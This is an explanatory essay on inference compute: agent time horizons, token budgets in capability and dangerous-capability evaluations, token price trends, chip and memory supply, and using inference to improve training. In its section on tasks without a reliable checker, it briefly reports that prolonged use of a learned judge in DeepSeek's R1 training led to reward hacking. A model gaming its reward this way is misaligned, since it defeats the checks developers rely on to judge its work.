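Even with large token budgets, agents do much worse on this kind of work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% time horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Part of the gap arises because METR's human times come from people new to a project,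 while researchers at these companies know their projects well. Naam mostly blames the messiness of real work, which larger token budgets would not remove.

### How METR, Epoch AI and ARC Prize set budgets

METR tries to give each model as large a token budget as it can use. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each task, with limits on tokens and time, and then checks whether the token budget was sufficient. If that check works, METR avoids the first error in the example above, but its trend then includes any growth in the amount of compute that models can use productively. The trend is therefore better suited to measuring what models can do than how quickly they improve at a given cost.

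A large token budget also does not help measure the trend when the tasks are too easy. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its January task set because too few of the tasks were long enough to challenge the best models.

Epoch AI's index combines scores from many benchmarks with no common budget, and it usually includes a model at a high reasoning setting. Epoch AI's tables list GPT-5 at "high" for the index and "medium" for METR's time horizons. They list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 thinking tokens for the index and 16,000 for the time horizons. The two therefore do not measure exactly the same systems. For the Erdős problems, however, Epoch AI set the same dollar limit for every model.

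ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, publishes the cost per task beside each score. Readers can therefore compare models that cost about the same and see when a record took far more money than the previous one, though this does not equalise the budgets. OpenAI's announcement of o3 shows why this is useful.

Models can rank differently under a token limit than under a dollar limit. An equal token limit favours large models, whose tokens cost more, while an equal dollar limit makes the result depend on prices on the day of the test. The harness also affects cost, so a model that seems to need a larger budget may only need a better harness. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an experiment in which different agent set-ups differed 33-fold in cost on identical tasks. In another comparison, one agent reached 40% on a web-browsing test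 for $1,577, and another, with a different model, reached 42% for $171.

### What budget a dangerous-capability test needs

Developers and governments test whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, and they may restrict the model if it passes a threshold. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million could wrongly conclude that the model was below the threshold.

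The right token budget depends on what an attacker could spend. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which is very little for a criminal group. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for about 1,000 runs. If each had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99%. A tester who made only ten runs would see no successes 95% of the time. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the target doesn't notice the failures, so it exaggerates the danger to a well-defended network. It is more realistic for work an attacker can do in private, such as looking for flaws in a copy of the software.

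Prices also matter, because a token budget that only a government can afford when a model is released may be one that many people can afford a year later. A developer that tests only at budgets widely affordable at release would then have to repeat the tests while the model is still in use. For open-weight models, retesting would come too late, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

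In his ICML talk, Brown proposed that testers report performance as a curve against compute, and that developers update their preparedness frameworks to account for realistic high-compute use. These frameworks are a company's policies on which capabilities it considers dangerous and what it will do about them. OpenAI's April 2025 version already called for testing models at their highest system settings with the best available harness. This suggests large budgets, but testers still choose the number of tokens and attempts.

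The token budget can affect whether a threshold appears to have been crossed, even if the threshold doesn't mention budgets. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks, based on METR's report and the policy, that Anthropic appears to have crossed it. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. In AISI's data, changing only the token budget changed the measured rate by 60%, so anyone applying such a threshold needs to know whether the budgets stayed the same throughout.

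The dispute over Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think concerned a similar gap. Deep Think is a mode in which the model spends much more compute on each question, and Google released it without its own model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. If capability depends on the budget, tests of the standard mode do not measure what the model can do in Deep Think. The argument that the underlying model's card also covers the new mode would hold only if Google had also tested the model with about as much compute as Deep Think uses.

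Nobody can test every model at every budget, so AISI is developing what it calls "minimum informative budgets". Testers would raise the budget until further increases no longer helped the model complete harder tasks, and treat only results from that point on as informative. This would show whether a low score comes from a weak model or from a test that ended too soon.

It is hard to tell whether a model has stopped improving when a task needs a lot of work before anything succeeds. On The Last Ones, where success took at least 30 million tokens, a tester who counted only complete successes would have found none at 10 million or 20 million tokens, and might have stopped testing. Scoring partial progress would help. So would including tasks of many lengths, because a model that has levelled off on short tasks may still need more tokens for long ones.

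AISI and Irregular suggest another guide for setting the budget, the cost per success with failed attempts included. This cost is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. A tester who wants to measure ability without wasting money can sensibly stop at the budget where this cost is lowest. That budget is less suitable as an upper limit in a safety test, because an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay several times as much per success.

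Large tests are expensive mainly because testers have to repeat them. At AISI's average of $10 per run, ten runs on each of 78 tasks would cost $7,800 per model. Hugging Face reports that comparing nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000 with one run per task, and would cost about $320,000 with eight. Longer tasks also raise the cost of each run. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens. A billion tokens would cost about $200 at the average rate in AISI's runs, or $10,000 if every token were new input at GPT-6 Astra's standard price. Academic groups and public institutes may be unable to pay for such tests, which would leave developers to judge their own models.

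Testers could save money by running a model at small budgets and extending the curve to larger ones. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. The example model that goes from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million gains 5.4 points per doubling, and at that rate it would reach 53% at a billion. But the curve might flatten long before then, as it did on HealthBench. It might also jump once the budget is large enough for a long task, as with The Last Ones.

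The success rates measured at small budgets are uncertain too. If the true rate is 5%, twenty attempts will all fail 36% of the time, and a tester who saw no successes would project a very different trend from one who saw two. AISI is working on forecasts of this kind but has not yet shown that they are accurate enough to replace expensive runs. A developer that relies on one should therefore at least check it against a few attempts at the largest budget it expects attackers to use.

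## Whether falling prices and chip supply keep pace

Ord expects long reasoning to slow AI progress because customers have to pay for it every time they use it. How long that remains a problem depends on how fast the price falls, and published estimates of the yearly drop range from 40% to more than tenfold. The estimates differ largely because some researchers track the price per token, while others track the least a customer can pay to reach a given score, with any model and any number of tokens. The cost of running the newest model at its best is a third measure, and it has been rising even as the price of reaching any given score has fallen.

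### The price per token

Providers rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year, and the average price of the models on sale rose slightly.

But the newer models were more capable for the same money. To allow for this, Zhu estimated how price depends on capability, with a separate term for each month. The changes in those terms imply that the price of a token from a model of constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

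Half of that decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall from January to July 2026, although the data are compatible with anything from a 17% fall to a 32% rise.

The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are used to measure capability. On six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check, models from different years scored differently than their overall capability would suggest, possibly because some had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of the models but reduced the estimated fall to about 30% a year.

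Price per token is an incomplete measure of the cost of reasoning, because a model with cheap tokens may use a great many of them.

### The price of a given score

*The Price of Progress*, a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, avoids this problem by pricing whole benchmark runs. For each model, the researchers multiplied the number of tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged. They then fitted this equation to prices from April 2024 to November 2025:

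log(cost of the run) = a + b × logit(score) + c × date

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The coefficient c is the rate at which the cost of reaching a given score changes. The main estimate, a fall of five to ten times a year, uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Including all models makes the estimated fall about half as large. The data are also sparse for some benchmarks, with only 21 prices for SWE-bench Verified compared with 138 for GPQA Diamond.

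The cost of a GPQA Diamond run fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest. This benefits users of long reasoning, since they are mostly paying for high scores.

A more recent estimate from Epoch AI shows a steeper decline. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question with a model that scores at least 81.25% has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. For each score, Epoch AI used the lowest cost across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, so its figure includes savings from shorter reasoning as well as cheaper tokens.

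FrontierMath results show that the number of tokens a task needs can fall while the price of each token rises. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. According to Epoch AI, the cost fell only about threefold, although the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens must therefore have cost nearly three times as much, as one would expect if it were a bigger model that did more computation per token. A threefold saving every eight months is about fivefold a year, which is at the low end of MIT FutureTech's range.

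Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but whether it rose or fell depended on the method and period. It rose 36% a year from April 2025 in one calculation and 120% a year from September 2025 in another, and fell 38% a year from March 2026 in a third. All the intervals include zero, and Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result that appeared in the paper's first version. The main difficulty is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate, so they neither support nor contradict it.

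These rates lead to very different costs. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can replicate the web interface of a complex economic model, at first for $50,000. Two years later, the job would cost $500 if prices fell tenfold a year and $2,000 if they fell fivefold. If token prices fell 40% a year and the job still took as many tokens, it would cost $18,000.

### Why prices fall and what could stop them

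Prices can fall because the technology improves or because competition forces providers to accept lower margins. To separate the two effects, MIT FutureTech looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so their prices should stay close to cost. After allowing for chips that deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, the researchers estimated that better algorithms cut costs about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes this figure for GPQA Diamond as 3.22, with a wide 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

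Improvements in algorithms and chips would together cut the price of reaching a given score about fourfold each year. If the price falls five- to tenfold a year in total, the remaining factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6 probably comes mostly from competition. Providers cannot keep cutting their margins once they are selling at cost, so this part of the fall should end.

In an earlier online post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, from the same group, divide the technical savings into two kinds. Techniques such as distillation, mixture-of-experts designs and training small models for longer reduce the number of active parameters a model needs for a given quality. Others, such as speculative decoding and better handling of the KV cache, make each parameter cheaper to use. Models can also learn to write less. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning substantially less wordy than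 Sonnet 3.7's.

Gundlach and colleagues found that input token prices were falling almost twice as fast as output token prices. A chain of thought consists entirely of output tokens, so someone who pays for long reasoning may save less than a blended price index suggests.

Epoch AI also gives reasons to doubt that the fast decline will last. There is probably some size below which a model cannot be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If a small model matches last year's best on GPQA Diamond but fails more often at ordinary work, the price of getting that score has fallen further than the price of the capability it is meant to measure. A customer might then have to keep paying for the large model.

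### What the newest models cost

While the price of a given score was falling, *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Developers were building bigger models and letting them reason for longer. If the best result today costs $100, the same result might cost $10 to $20 in a year, and the new best result might cost $300 to $1,800.

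A customer with a constant budget therefore keeps falling further behind the frontier. Suppose that each year the cost of the best result triples and the price of any given result falls tenfold. If the best result costs $100 today, next year's best will cost $300 and take almost another six months to come down to $100. A customer with $100 to spend then waits nearly 18 months for what the frontier achieves in 12, so the capability she can afford improves at about 68% of the frontier's pace. The table repeats this calculation for both ends of MIT FutureTech's estimates.

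| | Cost of the best result rises 3-fold a year | Cost of the best result rises 18-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given result falls 5-fold a year | 59% | 36% |
| Price of a given result falls 10-fold a year | 68% | 44% |

This agrees fairly well with a more direct estimate. At a constant cost per run, scores on GPQA Diamond improved at about half the usual rate. Rising costs made much less difference on a mock AIME and on SWE-bench Verified.

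The mock AIME result can be reconciled with Ord's analysis, which attributed 92% of one model's gain on such a test to longer reasoning, because Ord counted tokens while MIT FutureTech counted dollars across many models. A model can gain a lot from extra tokens without costing much more to run if each token has become cheap enough. Ord could therefore be right about the source of the gains and still overestimate how much customers will have to pay for them.

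The cost of reasoning slows progress for people with fixed budgets but doesn't stop it. People whose budgets grow as fast as frontier costs face no delay, and some budgets are growing very quickly. OpenAI reports that in October 2026, one in ten of its researchers used at least $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices, about twice the previous month's level.

Most customers have much cheaper options. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, found that a basic run cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra and at most $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. The two models don't do the work equally well, so these figures don't show which is better value for money.

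### How fast inference capacity is growing

Cheaper reasoning does not help customers if there are too few chips to run it. Researchers usually measure the supply of AI chips by how much arithmetic the chips can do. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that global capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

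Arithmetic speed, however, is a poor measure of how well chips serve agents, because memory is often the limit. Epoch AI therefore introduced the Inference Performance Index in November 2026, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. The index assumes each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The estimate depends on arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, the links between chips and support for low-precision numbers.

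Epoch AI's Jason Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up half of all computing power by mid-2026 but 73% of the capacity for agents. By the index, one GB300 can do as much agent work as eight older H200s.

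The index describes what the hardware should be able to do, not what providers get out of it. In a check with the model Kimi K3, GB300 chips achieved only about half the predicted throughput. If older chips come closer to their predicted throughput, because their software is more mature, real capacity has grown less than 4.6-fold.

Growth will probably also slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Total capacity cannot keep growing 4.6-fold a year if the additions grow only 3.3-fold. Nvidia's next generation brings a smaller improvement, with one VR200 equal to about 2.2 GB300s.

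These rates can be compared with growth in the cost of frontier runs, assuming cost roughly tracks the chip time they need. If the cost of a run triples each year, 4.6-fold growth in capacity allows about 50% more runs than the year before. If the cost grows 18-fold, the world's chips can do only about a quarter as many.

Funding may also limit growth. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that this spending has been growing fourfold a year. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five of the biggest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow within months, which would make them more dependent on savings and outside financing.

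### How many agents the chips could run

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate how many AI agents the supply of chips could support. They start with high-bandwidth memory because its availability limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. From projected memory shipments between 2025 and 2027, they calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips companies could build. They then combine this number with tests of how fast such chips serve current models and with the cost of an hour of agent work. The resulting estimate is 33 million to 171 million agents running at the same time on frontier models, or billions on efficient open ones.

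Agents can run constantly, so even 33 million of them would log as many hours as 139 million people working 40 hours a week. Li and Bye find that the agents could easily log more hours than all knowledge workers in the United States. But an hour of agent work could be worth far more than an hour of human work on a routine programming task, and nothing on a task the model cannot do.

The estimate also depends on forecasts of memory shipments, and Li and Bye warn that all this hardware could come into use later if data centres are delayed. Chips that laboratories use for training cannot run agents at the same time. The number of agents also depends on how much thinking each one does. If each agent used ten times as much computation per hour, for instance by running ten attempts side by side, the same chips would support only 3 million to 17 million agents.

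### The predicted shortage

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that inference capacity would likely run short soon, particularly for the long contexts that agents use. The GB200 and GB300 chips that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch estimated how many output tokens these chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6 at no less than 35 tokens per second for each user. Capacity for a model of constant size was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

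Epoch AI estimated that if all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, as had an estimate of the total for all providers.

If supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold, the ratio of demand to supply rises by a factor of 2.9 each year. The last two columns of the table show when demand would overtake supply at that rate if Epoch AI's estimates of the two applied to the same date.

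| Input tokens per request | Supply, output tokens per second | Shortage with low demand | Shortage with high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | after 4.3 years | after 18 months |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | after 3.2 years | after 5 months |
| 128,000 | 500 million | after 10 months | already |

The high figure for demand is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. It assumes that every one of these engineers spends the full $300 a day that Apple reportedly allows some staff, all of it on a cheap model. The low figure comes from average use at Meta, and even that is high for a typical company. But neither figure includes work outside software.

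The supply figures for long contexts are probably too low for agents, because they leave out reuse of the KV cache. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts account for more than 85% of agents' tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Raw token counts therefore also overstate the growth in demand for computation. But at these growth rates, even a tenfold increase in capacity from cache reuse would postpone the shortage by only about two years.

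Reusing the cache also shifts the shortage from computing power to memory. High-bandwidth memory accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024. The memory manufacturer Micron expects shortages of memory and storage to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

Demand cannot outgrow supply for long, because people can't use more tokens than chips produce. Epoch AI expects the price of the largest models to rise until some customers give up or switch to smaller ones. Everyday users might hardly notice, since small models are improving quickly enough to match today's frontier models before long. The shortage would most affect people who want very long reasoning from the newest models, and Brown's forecasts depend on that use.

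### Signs that cost is holding AI back

Rationing would be one sign that chip supply is falling behind demand. Anthropic has rationed use by reducing customers' quotas at peak hours, and has offered them incentives to use its models at other times. However, subscribers who pay a flat fee have little reason to limit their use, so a provider may need quotas even when it has enough chips for everyone willing to pay the full price. It would be stronger evidence of a shortage if providers began turning away customers who pay per token, for reasons other than safety.

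A rise in the price of a fixed capability would be stronger evidence of scarcity. An expensive new flagship model does not count, because it offers something that was not on sale before. Zhu's index stopped falling in the first half of 2026, which might be an early sign of scarcity, but it also paused between its drops in 2025. To find out whether completed work is getting more expensive, researchers would have to record each month how many tokens models use on the same tasks, as Zhu recommends, and keep buying the cheapest combination of model and effort that meets a given standard.

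Developers short of chips could also lower the default effort setting without changing any price. If a model's scores at its default setting dropped after release, but customers could still get the old scores by paying for higher effort, the developer would probably be saving on inference. Outside testers could check for such a drop by running the same questions at the default setting every month. Shorter reasoning alone would not prove that a developer had lowered the setting, since newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result.

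## Whether inference can be turned into better training

A developer can avoid part of the per-use cost that worries Ord by doing the reasoning before release and training the next model on the results. If the new model then solves the same problems with less thinking, the developer pays for the extra reasoning once, and each later use costs less.

### Generate, check and train

The basic procedure is a loop:

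1. The developer gives a model hard problems and a large inference budget, for long chains of thought or many attempts at each problem.
2. A program checks the results and discards the failures.
3. The developer trains a model on the successes.
4. The new model solves such problems more often or with fewer tokens. The developer gives it harder ones, and the loop starts again.

Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, each 50,000 tokens long. At DeepSeek's peak price for V4-Pro, each correct solution costs about $200, so 100,000 of them cost about $20 million. If the next model learns from these solutions to solve such problems at the first attempt, each new solution costs 20 cents. The $20 million adds two cents per question if it is spread over a billion later questions. The investment fails if the model learns only those particular problems, or if few people ask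 about similar ones.

Reinforcement learning, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, already works much like this. It is unclear how many times a developer can repeat the process and still benefit.

### The precedent in Go

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes how it started from a random network that estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. In each round, two copies played 25,000 games. Before every move, a search procedure called the network thousands of times to look ahead, so the program played far better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves chosen with search and the results of the games. This improved the network, which made the next round's search stronger.

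The program overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours, and within 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds, with an Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) of 5,185. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

Without search, the final network had a rating of 3,055, about professional level. Training had turned much of the search into fast judgement, but far from all of it. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the same network with search. More thinking at each use can thus still give a large advantage, even after a very successful training loop.

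Ord thinks a similar process could greatly speed up progress in language models, but he notes that, as of October 2025, no laboratory was known to have made it work. The gains might run out after a few rounds, or each round might need a larger model. Rounds could also take too long, partly because the developer has to wait for long attempts to finish.

### Distillation from a stronger model

DeepSeek's release of R1 provided the first large open example of distilling a reasoning model. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on long chains of thought written by R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared one of them, a seven-billion-parameter model, with the same model before distillation. The distilled model solved clearly more problems, whether each model had one attempt or many.

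These students imitate R1's long reasoning, so their answers take less compute mainly because each token uses fewer parameters, whereas AlphaGo Zero's training kept the network the same size and reduced the need for search. Distillation from a stronger model also cannot by itself improve on the best existing model, because the teacher has to be built first. To continue the loop, a developer needs a teacher that is better than the current best model, such as that model with a much larger inference budget.

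Newer models often need fewer tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5.2, for example, matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about a ninth of the output tokens. Successfully using inference to improve training would have this effect, but so would a larger model or better pre-training, and OpenAI has not published enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Sharpening or extending

The loop can continue only if the trained model outperforms its predecessor when both have a large inference budget. This happened in Go. But if reinforcement learning only helps a language model find in fewer attempts the solutions it could already find in 256, there will be nothing new to discover in the next round.

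Yue and colleagues tested this on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. They let each model attempt every problem many times, up to 1,024 on some tests, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

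A simplified example shows how this can happen. A base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and the other never. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the 25 school-level problems that were hardest for it but that it still solved, and found at least one with correct reasoning for 24 of the problems. The six training algorithms they tried gave similar results. After training, the model's score with one attempt was still more than 40 points below the base model's score with 256 attempts, so training had captured only part of what repeated attempts could find.

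*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. It found that the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts before that training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals and concludes that training changed which answers the model gave, but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

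Reinforcement learning can still be useful to customers, who rarely have a checker and the capacity to make 256 attempts. But these results cast doubt on the idea that a developer can keep improving a model by repeating the same training. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more reinforcement learning would change the result.

### Gains hidden by losses

In a reply, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that reinforcement learning does make new problems solvable, but that losses elsewhere hide the gains. Their explanation starts from the usual practice of making eight attempts at each training problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's chance per attempt is probably around one in eight. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is then:

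1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶ ≈ 1

Further training on that problem cannot raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model favour a few familiar solutions and lose others that it needs for other problems. In the main experiment, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised the one-attempt score only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. Luck could explain some of these changes, since a model with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt fails all 256 about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues provide better evidence by changing the training method to concentrate on problems the model rarely or never solved. When all eight attempts at a problem failed, their method made those wrong answers less probable so that the model would try something else.

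| Benchmark | Base model, 1 attempt | New method, 1 attempt | Base model, 256 attempts | Standard training, 256 attempts | New method, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% | 75.6% | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% | 37.1% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| MinervaMath | 24.4% | 37.1% | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The table is good evidence that a developer can avoid the narrowing Yue and colleagues found, but weaker evidence of new ability. Only the AIME score rose much at 256 attempts, and the increase amounts to three more problems solved on a 30-problem exam. The model had seven billion parameters, and all its training problems came from one set.

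Longer training has helped in some experiments. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites several studies in which success over many attempts rose substantially after reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* finds that sustained training modestly improves reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from learning to format answers. But Chen and colleagues found that more passes through the same problems can reduce what a model can solve, so the choice of problems probably matters as much as the length of training.

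### Building new skills from old ones

More controlled experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on strings of five digits. One moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems, none correctly carried out a sequence that combined them.

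Qu then gave some copies of the models worked examples of combined operations before applying the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows success rates on a single attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| 300 | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

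Gemma improved without examples, apparently by building on rare successes. According to its training logs, before reinforcement learning it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. With 100 examples, Qwen2.5's success rate over 64 attempts also rose, from 7% to 32%, so training did more than make common solutions more frequent.

A few accidental successes may explain why similar experiments disagree, though nobody has tested this directly. Qu cites work by Yuan and colleagues in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine two known functions. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, models that had seen two-part examples learned to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had seen none did not improve.

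The benefit also appears in models larger than Qu's. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined together and tested them on chains of three. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 78% accuracy, compared with 58% after ordinary reinforcement learning. New strategies seem much harder to learn. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy on mathematics problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero after training in most settings.

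The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that training sharpens abilities where the base model already succeeds, but may unlock new behaviour near the edge of what it can do. A larger inference budget during training can move that edge to harder problems. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is less than 1% in eight attempts but 63% in 1,000. The developer can then train on a problem from which the model would otherwise have learned nothing.

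Like extra attempts, mid-training can produce those first successes. Mid-training is further training on selected material before reinforcement learning. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike those in training, with the same total compute.

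### Tasks without a reliable checker

Mathematics and programming are the easiest cases for the loop because a program can check an answer or run tests. But checking only the final answer misses some bad reasoning. Of the hardest AIME problems Yue and colleagues examined by hand, the trained model answered six correctly but produced correct reasoning for only four.

An unreliable checker does more damage in training than when it lets one bad answer through to a customer. On hard problems, most of the answers it accepts can be wrong, and a developer who trains on thousands of these wrong answers teaches the next model to repeat the mistakes in ways the checker misses.

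Ord suggests that developers could still use the method for less clear-cut work. They could generate many essays, edit them intensively, judge their originality and accuracy, and train on the best. They could also use models to remove poor documents from human-written training data. But the result would depend on the judge's taste, and DeepSeek had to limit its use of a learned judge when training R1 because longer use led to reward hacking. Slow tests also limit the method, because a developer that must wait a year to find out whether a business plan worked gets very few successes to train on.

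### Smaller models trained for longer

A developer can also spend more on ordinary pre-training to make later inference cheaper. The usual recipe, Chinchilla scaling, uses about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best model for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of using the model. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, points out that ten times more training compute under this recipe makes the model about three times larger. Traditional scaling therefore also raises the cost of inference, since each token costs about three times as much to generate.

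Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, choose the model's size, its training data and the number of attempts together. With N parameters, D training tokens and k attempts, they minimise this estimate of error:

L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

The developer has a training budget of 6ND operations and an inference budget of 2Nk operations per token served, where N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and k is the number of attempts. In the scaling formula, E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models. With both budgets fixed, a smaller N makes each attempt weaker but allows more training data and more attempts.

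Roberts and colleagues fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, and it favoured much smaller models trained on far more data than the Chinchilla recipe recommends. They then compared actual models at equal budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best results were:

| | Chinchilla recipe | Smaller model, trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 455 million | 37 million |
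| Training tokens per parameter | about 21 | about 3,100 |
| Attempts within the inference budget | about 2 | about 27 |
| Success in at least one attempt | 27.3% | 49.9% |

The smaller models scored higher on all eight tasks, although both scores were close to zero on some of them. They kept this advantage after further training on particular tasks, but the recommended amount of data per parameter fell somewhat.

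The result counts as solved any problem where at least one attempt succeeds, so a user without a way to check the answers would benefit less. It concerns repeated attempts rather than long chains of thought, and every model had fewer than a billion parameters. The performance of a 37-million-parameter model that gets 27 guesses at a missing word is weak evidence about the best size for an agent that works for days. The general direction is still plausible, and developers already train small models on well over 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. Google trained Gemma 2 9B, for instance, on about 890 tokens per parameter.

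### Where the inference is spent

Ord distinguishes two extreme scenarios, in which developers use most of the extra inference compute either to run models for users or during training. He expects a mixture, but the extremes have very different consequences.

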